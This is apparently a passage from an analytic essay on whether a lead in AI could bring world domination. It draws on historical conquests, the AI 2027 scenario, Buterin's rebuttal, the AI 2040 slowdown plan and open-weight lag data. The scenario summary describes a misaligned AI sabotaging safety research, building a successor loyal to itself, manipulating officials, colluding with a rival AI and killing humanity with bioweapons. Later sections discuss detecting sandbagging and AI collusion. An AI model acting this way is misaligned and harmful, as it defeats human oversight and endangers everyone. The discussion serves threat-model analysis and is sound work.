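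Someone must also decide who passes the vetting, which gives that person or body power over everyone else. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes that qualified outsiders test the most capable models and that the government be able to block those with unacceptable risks. This power would cover only hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that worsens the other three risks, and it would come with safeguards against political favouritism. A block would keep a dangerous model from the public, but its developer might still use it internally. Unless outsiders could also monitor that use, the block would leave the developer as the model's only holder.

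## History: what earlier technological leads allowed

No one has yet had an AI far stronger than everyone else's, so writers look to older technologies to judge what such a lead would allow. Small bands of Spaniards brought down the Aztec and Inca empires, industrial Britain built the largest empire in history, and for four years the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. None of these leads gave anyone control of the whole world, but they are relevant to the argument's fourth and fifth premises, because each leader turned some of its advantage into power while others resisted or copied it.

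### The Spanish conquests

Hendrycks and colleagues write that a country with the only superintelligence might be as overwhelming as the conquistadors were to the Aztecs. But Daniel Kokotajlo writes in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* that the Spaniards' advantage was modest. Their guns took two minutes to reload, so they mostly fought with swords. Some swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good, and several times they came close to losing everything. Since they still conquered empires, Kokotajlo argues, an AI would not need godlike powers to do the same.

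According to Philip Hoffman's *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?*, Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca Empire in 1532 with 167 men and no local allies. They surprised and crushed the emperor's bodyguard of 5,000 to 6,000 and captured the emperor, Atahualpa. Four years later, 190 Spaniards with some local help held the city of Cuzco for a year against more than 100,000 Incas. In Mexico, by contrast, Hernán Cortés made the final attack on Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, with 904 Europeans and about 75,000 Native American allies.

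Historians disagree about how much of this to credit to technology. Matthew Restall gives guns very little credit in a passage reproduced in the Far Outliers blog post *Germs and Steel, Not Guns, Aided Early Conquistadors* (2012). Cannons were scarce and hard to move, powder got wet, and a man with a firearm was lucky to fire once before using it as a club. Steel swords mattered far more because they were longer and less brittle than the Aztecs' obsidian blades. Hoffman also credits horses, discipline and ships. Tenochtitlan stood on an island in a lake, where archers in canoes could attack anyone on the narrow causeways. Cortés ordered 13 small armed galleys, which his allies carried to the lake in pieces over some fifty miles of rough country. The galleys beat the canoes and cut off the city's food.

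Disease killed far more people than swords did. *Megadrought and Megadeath in 16th Century Mexico* (Acuna-Soto, Stahle and colleagues, 2002) puts deaths from smallpox in 1519 and 1520 at 5 to 8 million. *Towards a Comprehensive Definition of Pandemics and Strategies for Prevention* reports that the disease reached Tenochtitlan within five months and killed the ruler, Cuitláhuac, which left an inexperienced successor to face Cortés. But smallpox also killed Cortés's allies, and enough Aztec warriors survived to make him fight a three-month siege. The epidemics of 1545 and 1576, which killed another 7 to 17 million people, came too late to explain the conquest, though they may help explain why nobody reversed it. In Peru, an epidemic killed the Inca ruler and helped start a civil war that ended just as Pizarro arrived. Hoffman doubts that the disease was smallpox, but the war weakened the empire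 either way.

Portuguese expansion in Asia is a rough test of what technology could do without the help of disease, because Asians had the same immunity as Europeans. In 1511 Portuguese troops captured the port of Malacca from defenders who outnumbered them nearly twenty to one. But the Portuguese gained mostly ports and control of shipping in Asia. *Myths of military revolution* argues that Europeans expanded before the Industrial Revolution by finding local allies and, above all, by deferring to states they could not beat.

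Allies mattered even more in Mexico. Dyck (2024), in *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, reviews recent histories in which the Tlaxcalans and other peoples used the Spaniards for their own ends. One treats the fall of Tenochtitlan as the last stage of a larger war among the region's peoples. Hoffman replies that these peoples joined Cortés because they could not defeat the Aztecs without him. His weapons could open a gap in the Aztec lines for their many fighters to exploit. Kokotajlo adds that each victory brought more allies for the next battle.

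These accounts are more compatible than they first appear. Restall thinks expeditions like those of Cortés and Pizarro would very probably have failed if disease, local divisions or steel had been missing. If so, it makes little sense to assign each factor a percentage of the victory. The analogy with superintelligence would also be looser than Hendrycks and colleagues suggest, since the Aztecs drove Cortés out of their capital in 1520 and he needed tens of thousands of allies to retake it.

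The lead in weapons began to shrink quickly. Dyck mentions that Incas captured horses and forced Spanish prisoners to make gunpowder, and an independent Inca state held out in the mountains until 1572. Yet Spain ruled most of the region until the early nineteenth century by taking over the top of existing hierarchies and collecting tribute and labour through them. In the 1570s Spanish America had perhaps 150,000 people of Spanish descent and 8 to 10 million Native Americans, or about 60 for every Spaniard. The Spaniards had a much harder time with peoples who had no emperor to capture. The nomads of the Great Plains, for example, adopted some European technology and fought on into the nineteenth century.

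A lead of a few decades gave the Spaniards roughly three centuries of rule, because they had seized institutions that kept them in power after others learned to use their weapons. An actor that expects to catch up in AI within a year therefore can't assume that the leader will lose its gains when it loses its lead.

### Britain in the industrial revolution

Britain's lead was broader and took much longer to build. Davidson's growth analysis for Forethought uses the eightfold rise in Britain's share of world output over four centuries. At that rate, the British economy grew only about half a percentage point a year faster than the world's. By the mid-nineteenth century, Britain had higher output per head than any other country in Europe, Asia or the Americas, and most of its people lived in towns.

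Industry helped Britain and its neighbours conquer other continents, but European conquest began before industrialisation. Hoffman calculates that Europeans already held or had colonised 35 per cent of the world's land in 1800, when the Industrial Revolution had barely begun outside Britain, and 84 per cent by 1914, when they had steam gunboats and repeating rifles. Britain never came close to ruling the other industrial powers. In the AI Impacts essay on soft takeoff, Kokotajlo suggests that any one of the great powers of 1910 could have taken all of Africa, Asia and South America if the others had not opposed it.

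To keep British techniques at home, Parliament restricted the emigration of skilled workers from 1718 and later in the century banned the export of textile machinery. The laws failed because so many people knew how the machines worked. Samuel Slater, who had apprenticed in an English cotton mill, memorized the designs and sailed to the United States in 1789. Within a few years he had helped set up a successful water-powered spinning mill in Rhode Island. Other mechanics took their skills to Belgium and France. Machine makers also wanted foreign customers, and Parliament lifted the restriction on workers in 1824 and the ban on machinery in 1843. Davidson expects a country that tries to keep superintelligence to itself to face the same commercial pressure.

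According to *British Economic Growth and Development*, other countries were copying Britain's industrial revolution by the late nineteenth century, and by the early twentieth the United States had the highest income per head. The United States and Germany overtook Britain more by moving workers out of farming and developing their services than by improving their factories relative to Britain's. A follower can therefore overtake a leader without surpassing it in the field that gave it the lead. A country with slightly worse AI models, for example, might do so by using them in more of its economy.

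Kokotajlo still thinks a longer lead would have been decisive. He borrows the chess rating system, in which a player rated 400 points above another wins about 90 per cent of the time, and guesses that the Germany of 1939 would have had that advantage over the entire world of 1910. He gives the example of warships, where a single ship of a new type could sometimes defeat a whole fleet of the old type.

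Naval powers gained only short leads from new warship designs in the ironclad and dreadnought eras. France launched the first ocean-going ironclad warship in 1859, and Britain launched a larger one the next year. When Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought* in 1906, it made every existing battleship seem obsolete, but Germany launched a similar ship about two years later. The rivals watched each other closely and had similar shipyards, so a country could make older ships obsolete without getting far ahead.

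Kokotajlo's *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage) gives a reason to expect AI to be different. Spies in the Industrial Revolution had decades to steal from a whole economy, while an AI company could keep its ideas inside one organisation for the few months that mattered. This seems right about research ideas, but stolen model weights are easier to use than stolen industrial knowledge. Slater had to rebuild the machines from memory, with local craftsmen and materials, whereas someone who copies a model's weights has the finished product and needs only enough hardware to run it.

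### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States tested its first atomic bomb in July 1945 and destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August. No other country had an atomic bomb for the next four years, but the American stockpile was tiny. It held about nine bombs in mid-1946, 13 a year later and 50 in 1948, and a team of specialists needed about two days to assemble each one.

In May 1949 a committee of American officers under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon studied the plan for an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities. The committee expected the attack to kill up to 2.7 million people and destroy 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industrial capacity. It did not expect the Soviet Union to surrender, or the Soviet army to lose the ability to advance quickly into Western Europe. So the United States did not have a decisive advantage by Bostrom's definition, even though it had the strongest weapon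 in the world.

Soviet leaders seem to have understood the limits of the American nuclear monopoly. While it lasted, they tightened their control of Eastern Europe, and in 1948 they blockaded West Berlin. President Truman responded by supplying the city from the air. A threat to use the bomb to end the blockade would have been hard to believe, and carrying it out might have started a war that the United States could not finish with 50 bombs.

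American officials also tried to use the monopoly to bring about international control. In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations under which an international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic work, starting with the uranium mines. Inspectors would look for secret projects, and no country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment. The United States would give up its bombs only after the system was working.

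The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order, with bombs banned and destroyed first and controls set up afterwards. Each side's plan put the risk on the other. Baruch's would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and stop its own project while the United States still had bombs, whereas the Soviet plan would have required the United States to disarm before anyone could check whether a Soviet project continued. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and without Soviet agreement the plan was never carried out. A leader in AI that offered to share control after its rivals had stopped would face the same difficulty.

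Some people wanted the United States to use the atomic bomb while no other country had it. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, though some of Russell's statements were closer to an ultimatum to accept international control or face war. The American government never adopted the idea. NSC 68, a secret strategy review from April 1950, rejected it partly because many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant and because atomic strikes alone would probably not make the Soviet government give in. In the early 1960s, American officials considered crippling China's nuclear programme but did not do it.

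American officials misjudged how long they had before the Soviet Union built an atomic bomb. In July 1949 the CIA thought the Soviet Union would most probably have one in the middle of 1953. The first Soviet test took place eight weeks later, on 29 August. The American lead in hydrogen bombs was also short. The United States tested a full two-stage device in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested its own three years later. A government deciding whether to use a temporary lead in AI would have to estimate how far its rivals' secret projects had progressed, and might be just as wrong.

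Kokotajlo sees the Soviet atomic bomb project as some evidence that a technological lead can last, because it had spies inside the American project and still took four years longer. But the Soviets spent much of that time finding uranium and building reactors and plants to make plutonium. A government that already had large data centres could use stolen model weights almost at once. A government without them would be closer to the position of the Soviets in 1945, who had good designs but no plutonium.

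### What three cases can settle

Pizarro's conquest of the Inca Empire is enough to show that a small force can take over an empire without being stronger than everyone else combined. A monopoly on the strongest weapon does not always bring control of the world, since the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not gain such control.

It is much harder to learn how often such conquests happen. People remember Cortés and Pizarro because they won, but Restall says that failed Spanish expeditions outnumbered successful ones. He mentions early defeats in Yucatán and a disastrous journey into the Amazon. Asked about failures, Kokotajlo said that perhaps six to twelve parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved, and that no other empires there were as large as the two that fell. By these accounts, the success rate was 100% for attacks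 on the largest American empires and below half for all expeditions. Which rate is more relevant depends on whether a superintelligence's first opponent would be more like an empire with a single ruler or a scattered population in difficult terrain.

Even an unbiased sample of three technological leads would provide very little evidence about how often a lead brings world domination. If three randomly chosen leads all failed to bring it, the chance of domination per lead could still be as high as 63 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level (0.37³ is about 0.05). The three cases here were not chosen at random and are not much alike.

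Comparing these cases is more useful than averaging them. The Aztecs had never seen steel, horses or smallpox before the Spaniards arrived, and had only about two years to adapt. Britain and Germany traded, read the same scientific journals and built the same kinds of ships. A country with no advanced AI that faced a superintelligence might be in something like the Aztecs' position, while a rival developer a few months behind would be closer to Germany's. Wide access would move more countries from the Aztecs' position towards Germany's, although they would still need hardware and factories to make much use of the AI.

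### Adaptation in war

In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (Perry World House, University of Pennsylvania, 2025), the political scientist Alex Weisiger accepts that artificial general intelligence would give an army real advantages. But he expects, from the general nature of war, that opponents would adapt in ways that limit them.

Weisiger first argues that even an AI that found the best available strategy would lose a good deal of the time, because opponents in war learn to be unpredictable. Suppose an attacker must choose between two mountain passes and the defender has enough troops to hold only one. If the defender picks by tossing a coin, and the attacker wins only at the empty pass, the attacker wins half the time however intelligent it is. Weisiger's historical example is the German invasion of France in 1940, which succeeded through a brilliant deception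 but could have ended with the German army surrounded if French and British generals had reacted sooner.

Choosing which pass to guard by coin toss protects the defender only against better planning. If the attacker also has weapons good enough to win 80 per cent of the time at the guarded pass, it wins 90 per cent of the time overall, and the defender can't lower that figure by being unpredictable. Weisiger's argument is therefore stronger against an AI that advises an ordinary army than against one that has had time to equip that army with better weapons.

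Weisiger deals with new weapons separately. In Ukraine, each side answered the other's drones with jamming and simple nets, and whatever works best becomes the enemy's main target. An army that relied on AI-controlled machines would lose them quickly, so how fast its factories could replace them would limit what it could do. In cyberwar, defenders can disconnect their most important systems from outside networks, and he sees no reliable way for an AI to reach them. Attackers have sometimes reached disconnected systems, as the Stuxnet worm did at an Iranian uranium plant, but that took a long operation against one target, and disabling a whole country's defences at once would be far harder.

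Nuclear weapons are a more serious barrier. Weisiger finds it almost impossible to imagine a rational government attempting a disarming strike while nuclear weapons are easier to hide than to find. Hendrycks and colleagues list breakthroughs that could change this, including sensors that reveal submarines, methods of locating mobile launchers, and missile defences good enough to stop a counterattack. They distinguish a "strategic monopoly", which would need such breakthroughs, from "subnuclear dominance", which would let a country subdue others without cancelling their nuclear deterrents. If Weisiger is right that nuclear weapons are easier to hide than to find, superintelligence might bring subnuclear dominance but not a strategic monopoly.

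A victor would also have to rule the people it defeated, which proved difficult for the United States in Afghanistan and Iraq. Weisiger thinks AI could make this harder, because people might resist more stubbornly if they suspected that a message was AI-generated propaganda. He doubts that even a reliable nuclear monopoly would settle everyday disputes, because nuclear powers have often struggled against countries without nuclear weapons. The Spanish conquests are a partial counterexample to the difficulty of ruling, since Spain governed millions of people through their own hierarchies. Obedient AI officials and soldiers, which Forethought fears, could also make a ruler depend much less on local consent than the Americans did in Afghanistan.

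The main reply to these historical comparisons is that earlier leads did little to speed up their own growth. Spanish victories brought allies and British profits paid for more machines, so there was some feedback. But having swords didn't help anyone design better ones, and the first atomic bombs didn't help physicists invent the next ones. Hendrycks and colleagues describe superintelligence as a way to speed up all later military innovation. The same delay would then leave a follower much further behind, as with the fast-growing economies in Davidson's analysis.

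This most weakens the part of Weisiger's argument that relies on opponents having time to respond. Both sides in Ukraine invent at roughly the speed of human engineers. A leader whose AI produced a new drone design every week would have about 13 designs by the time a defender who needed three months had found an answer to the first. But if the leader's factories also needed three months to switch designs, most of those drones would still be unbuilt when the defender was ready.

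## Scenarios: whether slightly weaker AI can defend against the strongest

Whether a defender whose AI is a few months behind can hold off a superintelligence depends on details that historical comparisons leave out, such as who runs the factories and what the second-best AI is doing. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) gives such details in a story of how one AI takes over the world. Vitalik Buterin replied that people with slightly weaker AI could protect themselves.

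### How the leading AI takes control

The leader in the story is OpenBrain, an invented American company with 20 per cent of the world's AI computing power in August 2027. Its Chinese rival, DeepCent, has 10 per cent and is two months behind, partly because Chinese spies stole the weights of an earlier OpenBrain model. By September, OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of its Agent-4 system at about 50 times human speed and makes a year's progress in algorithms every week. At that pace, a two-month lead amounts to more than eight years of progress at the ordinary rate.

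Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning that its aims differ from the ones its developers tried to give it. It and its successors gain control in five steps:

1. In autumn 2027, a weaker model finds signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging safety research. A committee of company and government officials votes 6–4 to keep using it, because DeepCent is so close behind.
2. Agent-4 designs the next model, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4 instead of the company. Agent-5 gives officials excellent advice, and they grant it more and more autonomy.
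3. In 2028, the American and Chinese AIs each persuade their own armed forces that the other side is building terrifying weapons. Both governments open special economic zones where AI directs the factories, which make a million robots a month by the end of the year.
4. In 2029, the two AIs propose a peace deal under which one jointly designed system, Consensus-1, replaces them both. It secretly serves their aims and has no rival.
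5. In mid-2030, Consensus-1 releases a dozen biological weapons that spread without symptoms. Once they have reached almost everyone, it triggers them with a chemical spray and sends drones after the survivors.

Kokotajlo and colleagues also wrote an ending in which OpenBrain slows down and people stay in control.

In the version where people lose, almost nobody can resist. Officials depend on Agent-5, other governments watch the arms build-up in horror, and no third developer has AI powerful enough to matter. Medicine advances enough to cure most diseases, but nobody builds effective defences against new ones. DeepCent's AI is strong enough to recognise what Agent-5 is doing, and responds by secretly making a deal with it. The ending therefore depends at least as much on DeepCent's AI also being misaligned as on the size of OpenBrain's lead.

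### Giving the defenders powerful AI too

In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025) accepts the story's rapid progress for the sake of argument but objects that only one side seems to benefit from it. If the strongest AI can cover fields and forests with factories by 2030, the second strongest should be able to fit buildings with sensors, lamps and filters by then.

He begins with disease, and estimates that several measures together could cut the spread of airborne infections 10 to 20 times:

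- Filters, ventilation and ultraviolet light might cut it four-fold.
- Tests that tell people within hours that they are infected, so that they can isolate, might cut it three-fold.
- Even a crude boost to the immune defences of the airways might cut it by a factor of 1.5.

These rough guesses multiply to an 18-fold cut. Buterin thinks this would stop even measles. Someone with measles typically infects 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity, so an 18-fold cut would bring the number down to one or less, and outbreaks would die out. A ten-fold cut would leave it between 1.2 and 1.8, so outbreaks would still grow. His claim about measles therefore depends on the upper end of his range.

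A weapon that spreads without symptoms would also have to escape detection. Common PCR tests look for known genetic sequences, but newer methods could search the environment for unfamiliar ones. Buterin expects these methods to catch even a set of agents that become dangerous only in combination. He admits that his measures don't cover mosquito-sized drones or mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image versions of biological molecules). But he doubts that either could kill everyone suddenly, and thinks a high chance of partial failure might deter an AI from attacking.

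He expects defence to win eventually in computer security, though he says he is more optimistic about this than most experts. An attacker with the only superintelligent bug-finder would find many flaws at first. But if developers had similar tools, they could remove the flaws before releasing their software. He supports this with a falling trend in bug rates, but the trend comes from an AI-generated survey, which is weak evidence.

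His case is stronger where developers can prove that their code is secure. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws. The defender's AI finds and fixes 950 of them, but the attacker's AI can find 990, including all of those. The attacker still has 40 ways in and needs only one. A mathematical proof that the program has no flaws of a certain kind would remove this disadvantage, because there would be none for even a much cleverer attacker to find. The defender's AI would need to be able to write the proof, but it wouldn't need to match the attacker's.

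A proof doesn't cover faulty hardware or a mistaken description of what the program should do. Buterin wants people to be able to verify hardware too, and expects some flaws to remain where human intentions are hard to specify. He adds that if 100 million superintelligent copies couldn't write secure code, superintelligence would be much weaker than the story assumes. That is a good reason to think secure code would be possible in that world, but hospitals and power companies would still have to replace their old software in time.

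The last danger he considers is that an AI might talk people out of defending themselves. He wants a less centralised flow of information, and personal AI that runs on people's own devices and is loyal to them. If a superintelligent AI tried to persuade someone, their own slightly less intelligent AI could then help them analyse the arguments. Supplying everyone quickly would be difficult, so he suggests starting with politicians, civil servants and key company staff.

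Agent-5 doesn't need superhuman persuasion, though. Kokotajlo and colleagues think their scenario would work even if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. Officials trust it because its advice is excellent and nothing has visibly gone wrong. A personal AI that checked for manipulative messages might find very few. To be useful, it would have to convince officials that good advice was serving Agent-5's own plan.

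Buterin names three preconditions for these defences to work. First, local authorities must run physical security in different places, and Consensus-1 must not control all of them. Second, Consensus-1 must be unable to hack and disable all of their defences at once. Third, it must not control information so completely that nobody wants to build defences. He thinks the first precondition may or may not hold, since governments might choose local and open-source technology or might all come to depend on one contractor, such as the data company Palantir.

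He therefore concludes that wide access to powerful AI helps preserve a balance of power, since defence is unrealistic mainly where one actor gets far ahead. In his view, this makes it riskier to oppose open-weight models or to race to beat China. He also prefers protecting potential victims to the usual remedy in discussions of the vulnerable world hypothesis, which is to have a single dominant power watch everyone.

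Buterin still does not want faster progress at the frontier, even from open-weight developers. He considers superintelligence in 10 years safer than in three, and in 30 years safer still. He suggests a treaty on the most advanced hardware that would not exempt armed forces.

### Time to install a defence

Kokotajlo (2025) replied on the forum LessWrong in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*. He agreed that opposing open-weight models could be risky, and that building one dominant AI isn't the only way forward. But he disagreed about the offence-defence balance, meaning the resources needed to attack compared with those needed to defend. He thinks attackers generally have the advantage with AI.

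Kokotajlo and Tom Davidson disagreed about how much a six-month lag would matter. Kokotajlo accepted that a friendly superintelligence could install countermeasures quickly, but thought one six months behind would probably lose. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier. Davidson replied that taking over and building physical defences would both take years, so six months shouldn't matter much.

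A defence is ready in time if

defender's lag + time to install < attacker's time to prepare

In the story, about 31 months pass between OpenBrain's first use of Agent-5 and the attack. A defender six months behind would have 25 months to install its defences, and one three months behind would have 28. On this timeline, Davidson is right that the lag matters little. The harder problem is refitting most of the world's buildings in about two years. But if a cyberattack took two weeks to prepare, defenders with either lag would be too late unless their protections were already in place.

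Agent-5 could wait because almost nobody was resisting. Kokotajlo and colleagues suggest it could plausibly have attempted an open coup in December 2027, though it would have risked being shut down. If it had seen its rivals building defences, it might have taken that risk.

Incomplete coverage also makes the biological measures much weaker. Suppose better air reaches only the places where half of all transmission happens. Transmission then falls to 0.5 + 0.5/4, or about 63 per cent of its old level, which is a 1.6-fold cut instead of a four-fold one. If the other two measures also had half their full coverage, the total cut would be 2.9-fold instead of 18-fold. That would stop a disease that each infected person passes to two others, but not measles, and a weapon's designer could aim for something that spreads like measles.

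Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, doubted that people would prepare at all. He asked why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis before the problem appeared. That is only one example, but Buterin's measures do require governments to spend heavily before an attack. Powerful AI would make filters cheaper, but officials might still not order them.

### When one failure is enough

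Suppose 20 regions run their own defences, and each has a 90 per cent chance of holding. If a breach in any one of them is fatal for everyone, the chance of survival is only 12 per cent (0.9²⁰). If the attacker has to break all 20, even defences with a 20 per cent chance of holding give about a 99 per cent chance that at least one region holds.

An attack on nuclear command systems could be of the first kind, because one breach might start a world war. A plague meant to kill everyone is closer to the second, as long as each region can protect its own people. The 99 per cent figure depends on the regions failing independently. If they all run the same software and one flaw opens every system, it falls to 20 per cent. The need for independence is a good reason for Buterin's first precondition, but local control offers little protection if every local authority buys from the same supplier.

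Kokotajlo thinks such defences might prevent a sudden, complete defeat, and agrees that real events would probably be messier than the story. But to win, France would have to protect its power grid from hacking and also beat an army of robots and drones from the factories of both the United States and China.

Lukas Finnveden, another participant, pointed out that a country could divide control of its military among AI systems from several companies, so that no single system commanded all of it. Kokotajlo expected the United States to reject this because it would slow the race with China.

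The risk of partial failure also would not deter every attacker. An AI that depends on people's trust would lose that trust if it attacked and failed, but Consensus-1 would have much less to lose in 2030, when it already runs the factories and the drones.

### Whether defenders can trust their own AI

Kokotajlo's strongest reply is that the defenders might have no friendly superintelligence. He expects the leading companies to buy, merge with or crush their competitors, so nearly all new technology would come from misaligned systems. He thinks a rival that made its AI trustworthy would fall more than three months behind.

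If the attacker's AI also designs the defences, it can deliberately design them badly. One commenter imagined an AI that invents a virus and then sells filters that stop every virus except that one. Davidson suggested that OpenBrain's staff check for sabotage by asking the AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and asking human experts for their own 50. If the AI missed an excellent idea, that would be some evidence of sabotage, and the staff could train it not to hold back.

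Kokotajlo thought the AI could run many impressive projects while neglecting the few that would stop it, and that people would never agree on what the neglect meant. He compared this to outside experts criticising OpenAI for not adopting their favourite reforms, criticism that doesn't convince the public the company is evil. When Finnveden replied that pressure from nearly everyone would work better than pressure from a few non-profits, Kokotajlo conceded that things would be different if the whole company distrusted its AI. Davidson's check might therefore work for staff who were suspicious from the start, but OpenBrain's leaders are not suspicious.

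More developers could help, because one with a trustworthy AI might be enough. If five developers each have a 30 per cent chance of building one, and their chances are independent, at least one succeeds 83 per cent of the time. If they all succeed or fail together, the chance that at least one succeeds is 30 per cent. Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, argued that even hundreds of companies would train their models with similar methods and data. People would also need to recognise which AI was trustworthy. Eli Lifland, one of Kokotajlo's co-authors, thought being able to evaluate AI would matter more in 2028 than being able to build a trustworthy one.

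Several misaligned AIs might also work together, as they do in the story. Finnveden thinks they could probably overthrow humanity and divide the gains. Another commenter suggested that humans could offer one of three AIs 80 per cent of all future resources to betray the other two. If the plot were certain to succeed and the AIs took a third each, the offer would be better only if that AI saw at least a 42 per cent chance that the humans would win and keep their promise.

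Davidson thinks people have an advantage here, since courts and contracts can back their promises, while AIs plotting to break the law have less reason to trust each other. But an AI also has to believe people will make the offer. Finnveden put the chance that they would below 50 per cent, even if the offer would prevent a takeover.

The situation is different if the leader's AI obeys a president or chief executive who wants to dominate everyone else. The rivals' AIs would then have no shared plot to join, as long as they obeyed their own owners. That removes the most serious objection to Buterin's argument, but the leader could still buy up its rivals or build a much larger army.

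### Slowing the leader and publishing its methods

The AI Futures Project published another scenario, *AI 2040*, in July 2026, calling it "a recommendation, not a prediction". In it, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* describes the proposal as a "verified slowdown" in which several companies in several countries advance together. Kokotajlo told Axios that companies should be open about "everything but the model weights".

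Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains how this would work. Chip makers sell only to licensed customers, and inspectors trace an estimated 98.5 per cent of existing AI chips. The two countries then move these chips to data centres that both can inspect, agree on a limit to AI capabilities, and raise it together. In the mid-2030s they pause the limit at the level of top human experts. AI systems from other companies and countries monitor each model and alert people to anything suspicious.

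The gap between leader and followers narrows because the leader can't pass the limit, while its published research lets the others catch up. In the copying model from earlier, a follower closes about 11 per cent of the gap each month. If publication raised that to, say, 20 per cent (an invented figure), copying alone would halve the gap in about three months instead of six once the leader stopped.

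Published methods wouldn't close the gap in chips or factories. Alexander gives the example of an American economy growing by 150 per cent a year while China's grows by 100 per cent. After ten years, the ratio of the American economy to China's would have risen about nine-fold. The plan therefore also limits economic growth to one doubling a year.

Keeping the weights private is partly a precaution against cheating. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* reproduces the AI Futures Project's warning that a secret group with the weights of a top-expert model might need only about two months to reach superintelligence. Private weights are also meant to stop people from misusing the models without safeguards, especially since the project thinks attackers have a very large advantage in biological weapons. Anyone could still use the models through a service.

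The plan differs most from Buterin's ideas here, although both combine a slowdown with diffusion. A personal AI that runs on its owner's device needs its weights on that device. Under the plan, the owner would have to either use a model weaker than the frontier or trust a company's service. Inspectors could check how the company had trained its model, which might make the service easier to trust.

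If the deal collapsed, both countries might have 10 or 100 times as much computing power as when they signed it, and the race would be much faster. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), Kokotajlo describes a way to reverse the build-up. The United States would put its new data centres in Mongolia and China would put its own in Canada, where each country could threaten the other's data centres without attacking its homeland. Each would have to accept that it could lose its most valuable machines in a crisis, which seems a lot to ask.

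A response, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that the plan covers visibility and deterrence in detail but lacks procedures for making decisions. This is a serious gap, because the two governments would have to agree repeatedly on when a more capable model was safe to build. The plan's supporters see only a 5 to 20 per cent chance that governments will adopt something like it, and Kokotajlo sees about a 15 per cent risk of total catastrophe even if they do. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He argues that this would slow both countries, because Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress.

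### What a detailed story can show

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the first scenario by repeatedly asking what would happen next, and drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. This is a good way to find gaps in an argument, because the writer has to decide who builds the defences and when, rather than assume that someone will. Kokotajlo challenged Buterin to write a scenario of his own, and predicted that nobody in it would be able to build the personal analysers before 2028, when OpenBrain's AI might already be undermining anyone who tried.

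But adding detail to a story doesn't make it more likely. An AI takeover by plague in mid-2030, after a secret deal with a Chinese AI, can't be more probable than an AI takeover of any kind. If a story has ten steps, and each has an 80 per cent chance of happening once the earlier ones have, the chance of the whole sequence is about 11 per cent.

Critics who refute one step of a scenario face a similar limit. Demski argued that a superintelligence would probably find a better way to kill people than any that people can think of, so a failed plague wouldn't save them. That is a fair point about the scenario, but it makes the general claim very hard to test. If no failed method can count against the claim, its supporters need evidence from outside the scenario.

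Some of that evidence could come from the forecasters' record. In August 2021, Kokotajlo correctly predicted training runs costing $100 million and American controls on chip exports. Those were forecasts of trends and policy, but his dispute with Buterin is about a struggle between systems more capable than any person. Kokotajlo and colleagues compare writing about such systems to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. They considered their forecast up to 2026 much better grounded than the rest, and thought progress during 2027 could plausibly be about five times faster or slower than they described.

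In November 2026 the AI Futures Project concluded that the intelligence explosion would probably happen in 2027 after all. If it does, that will be some evidence that the group is good at forecasting AI research, but not evidence about whether a rival's AI would fight the leader's AI or join it.

Readers can also learn from a scenario by changing one assumption at a time. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) puts two strong rivals only one month behind OpenBrain, because several companies seemed to be competing for the lead at the start of 2026. The original story put OpenBrain's rivals three to nine months behind. Researchers can measure which gap is closer to the real one.

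## Measurements: how far widely available models trail the strongest

Researchers use test scores to estimate how far open-weight models lag behind closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. They take the highest score any open-weight model has reached and find the date a closed model first scored at least as well. The lag is the time since that date.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap as of 3 December 2026. The best open-weight model that day, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337 on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was nearly six months behind.

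The lag grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open-weight model, so a figure from release day shows the lag at its smallest. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, was 64 days behind the frontier when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November. An average over several months gives a fairer picture.

This method compares a trailing model with earlier leading models, so a sudden leap by the leader doesn't affect the result. In July 2026 the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) estimated in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that an earlier model, Kimi K3, was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. Anthropic had announced the much stronger Claude Mythos Preview in April, but including it left the figure unchanged because Kimi K3 was still catching up with models from before the leap. The blogger also estimated how long Chinese developers would need to match Mythos Preview,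 with different trend lines giving central estimates of 8.6 to 11 months from its announcement.

Kimi K3.1 Pro may have matched Mythos Preview sooner. Its weights came out seven months after the announcement, and it outscored Claude Fable 5, which was roughly as capable as Mythos Preview by scaling01's figures. The two comparisons use different indexes, so this is only a rough check. The forward-looking lag matters more for the argument's fifth premise, because it is the time a leader has before others can do what it can do now.

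### The Epoch Capabilities Index

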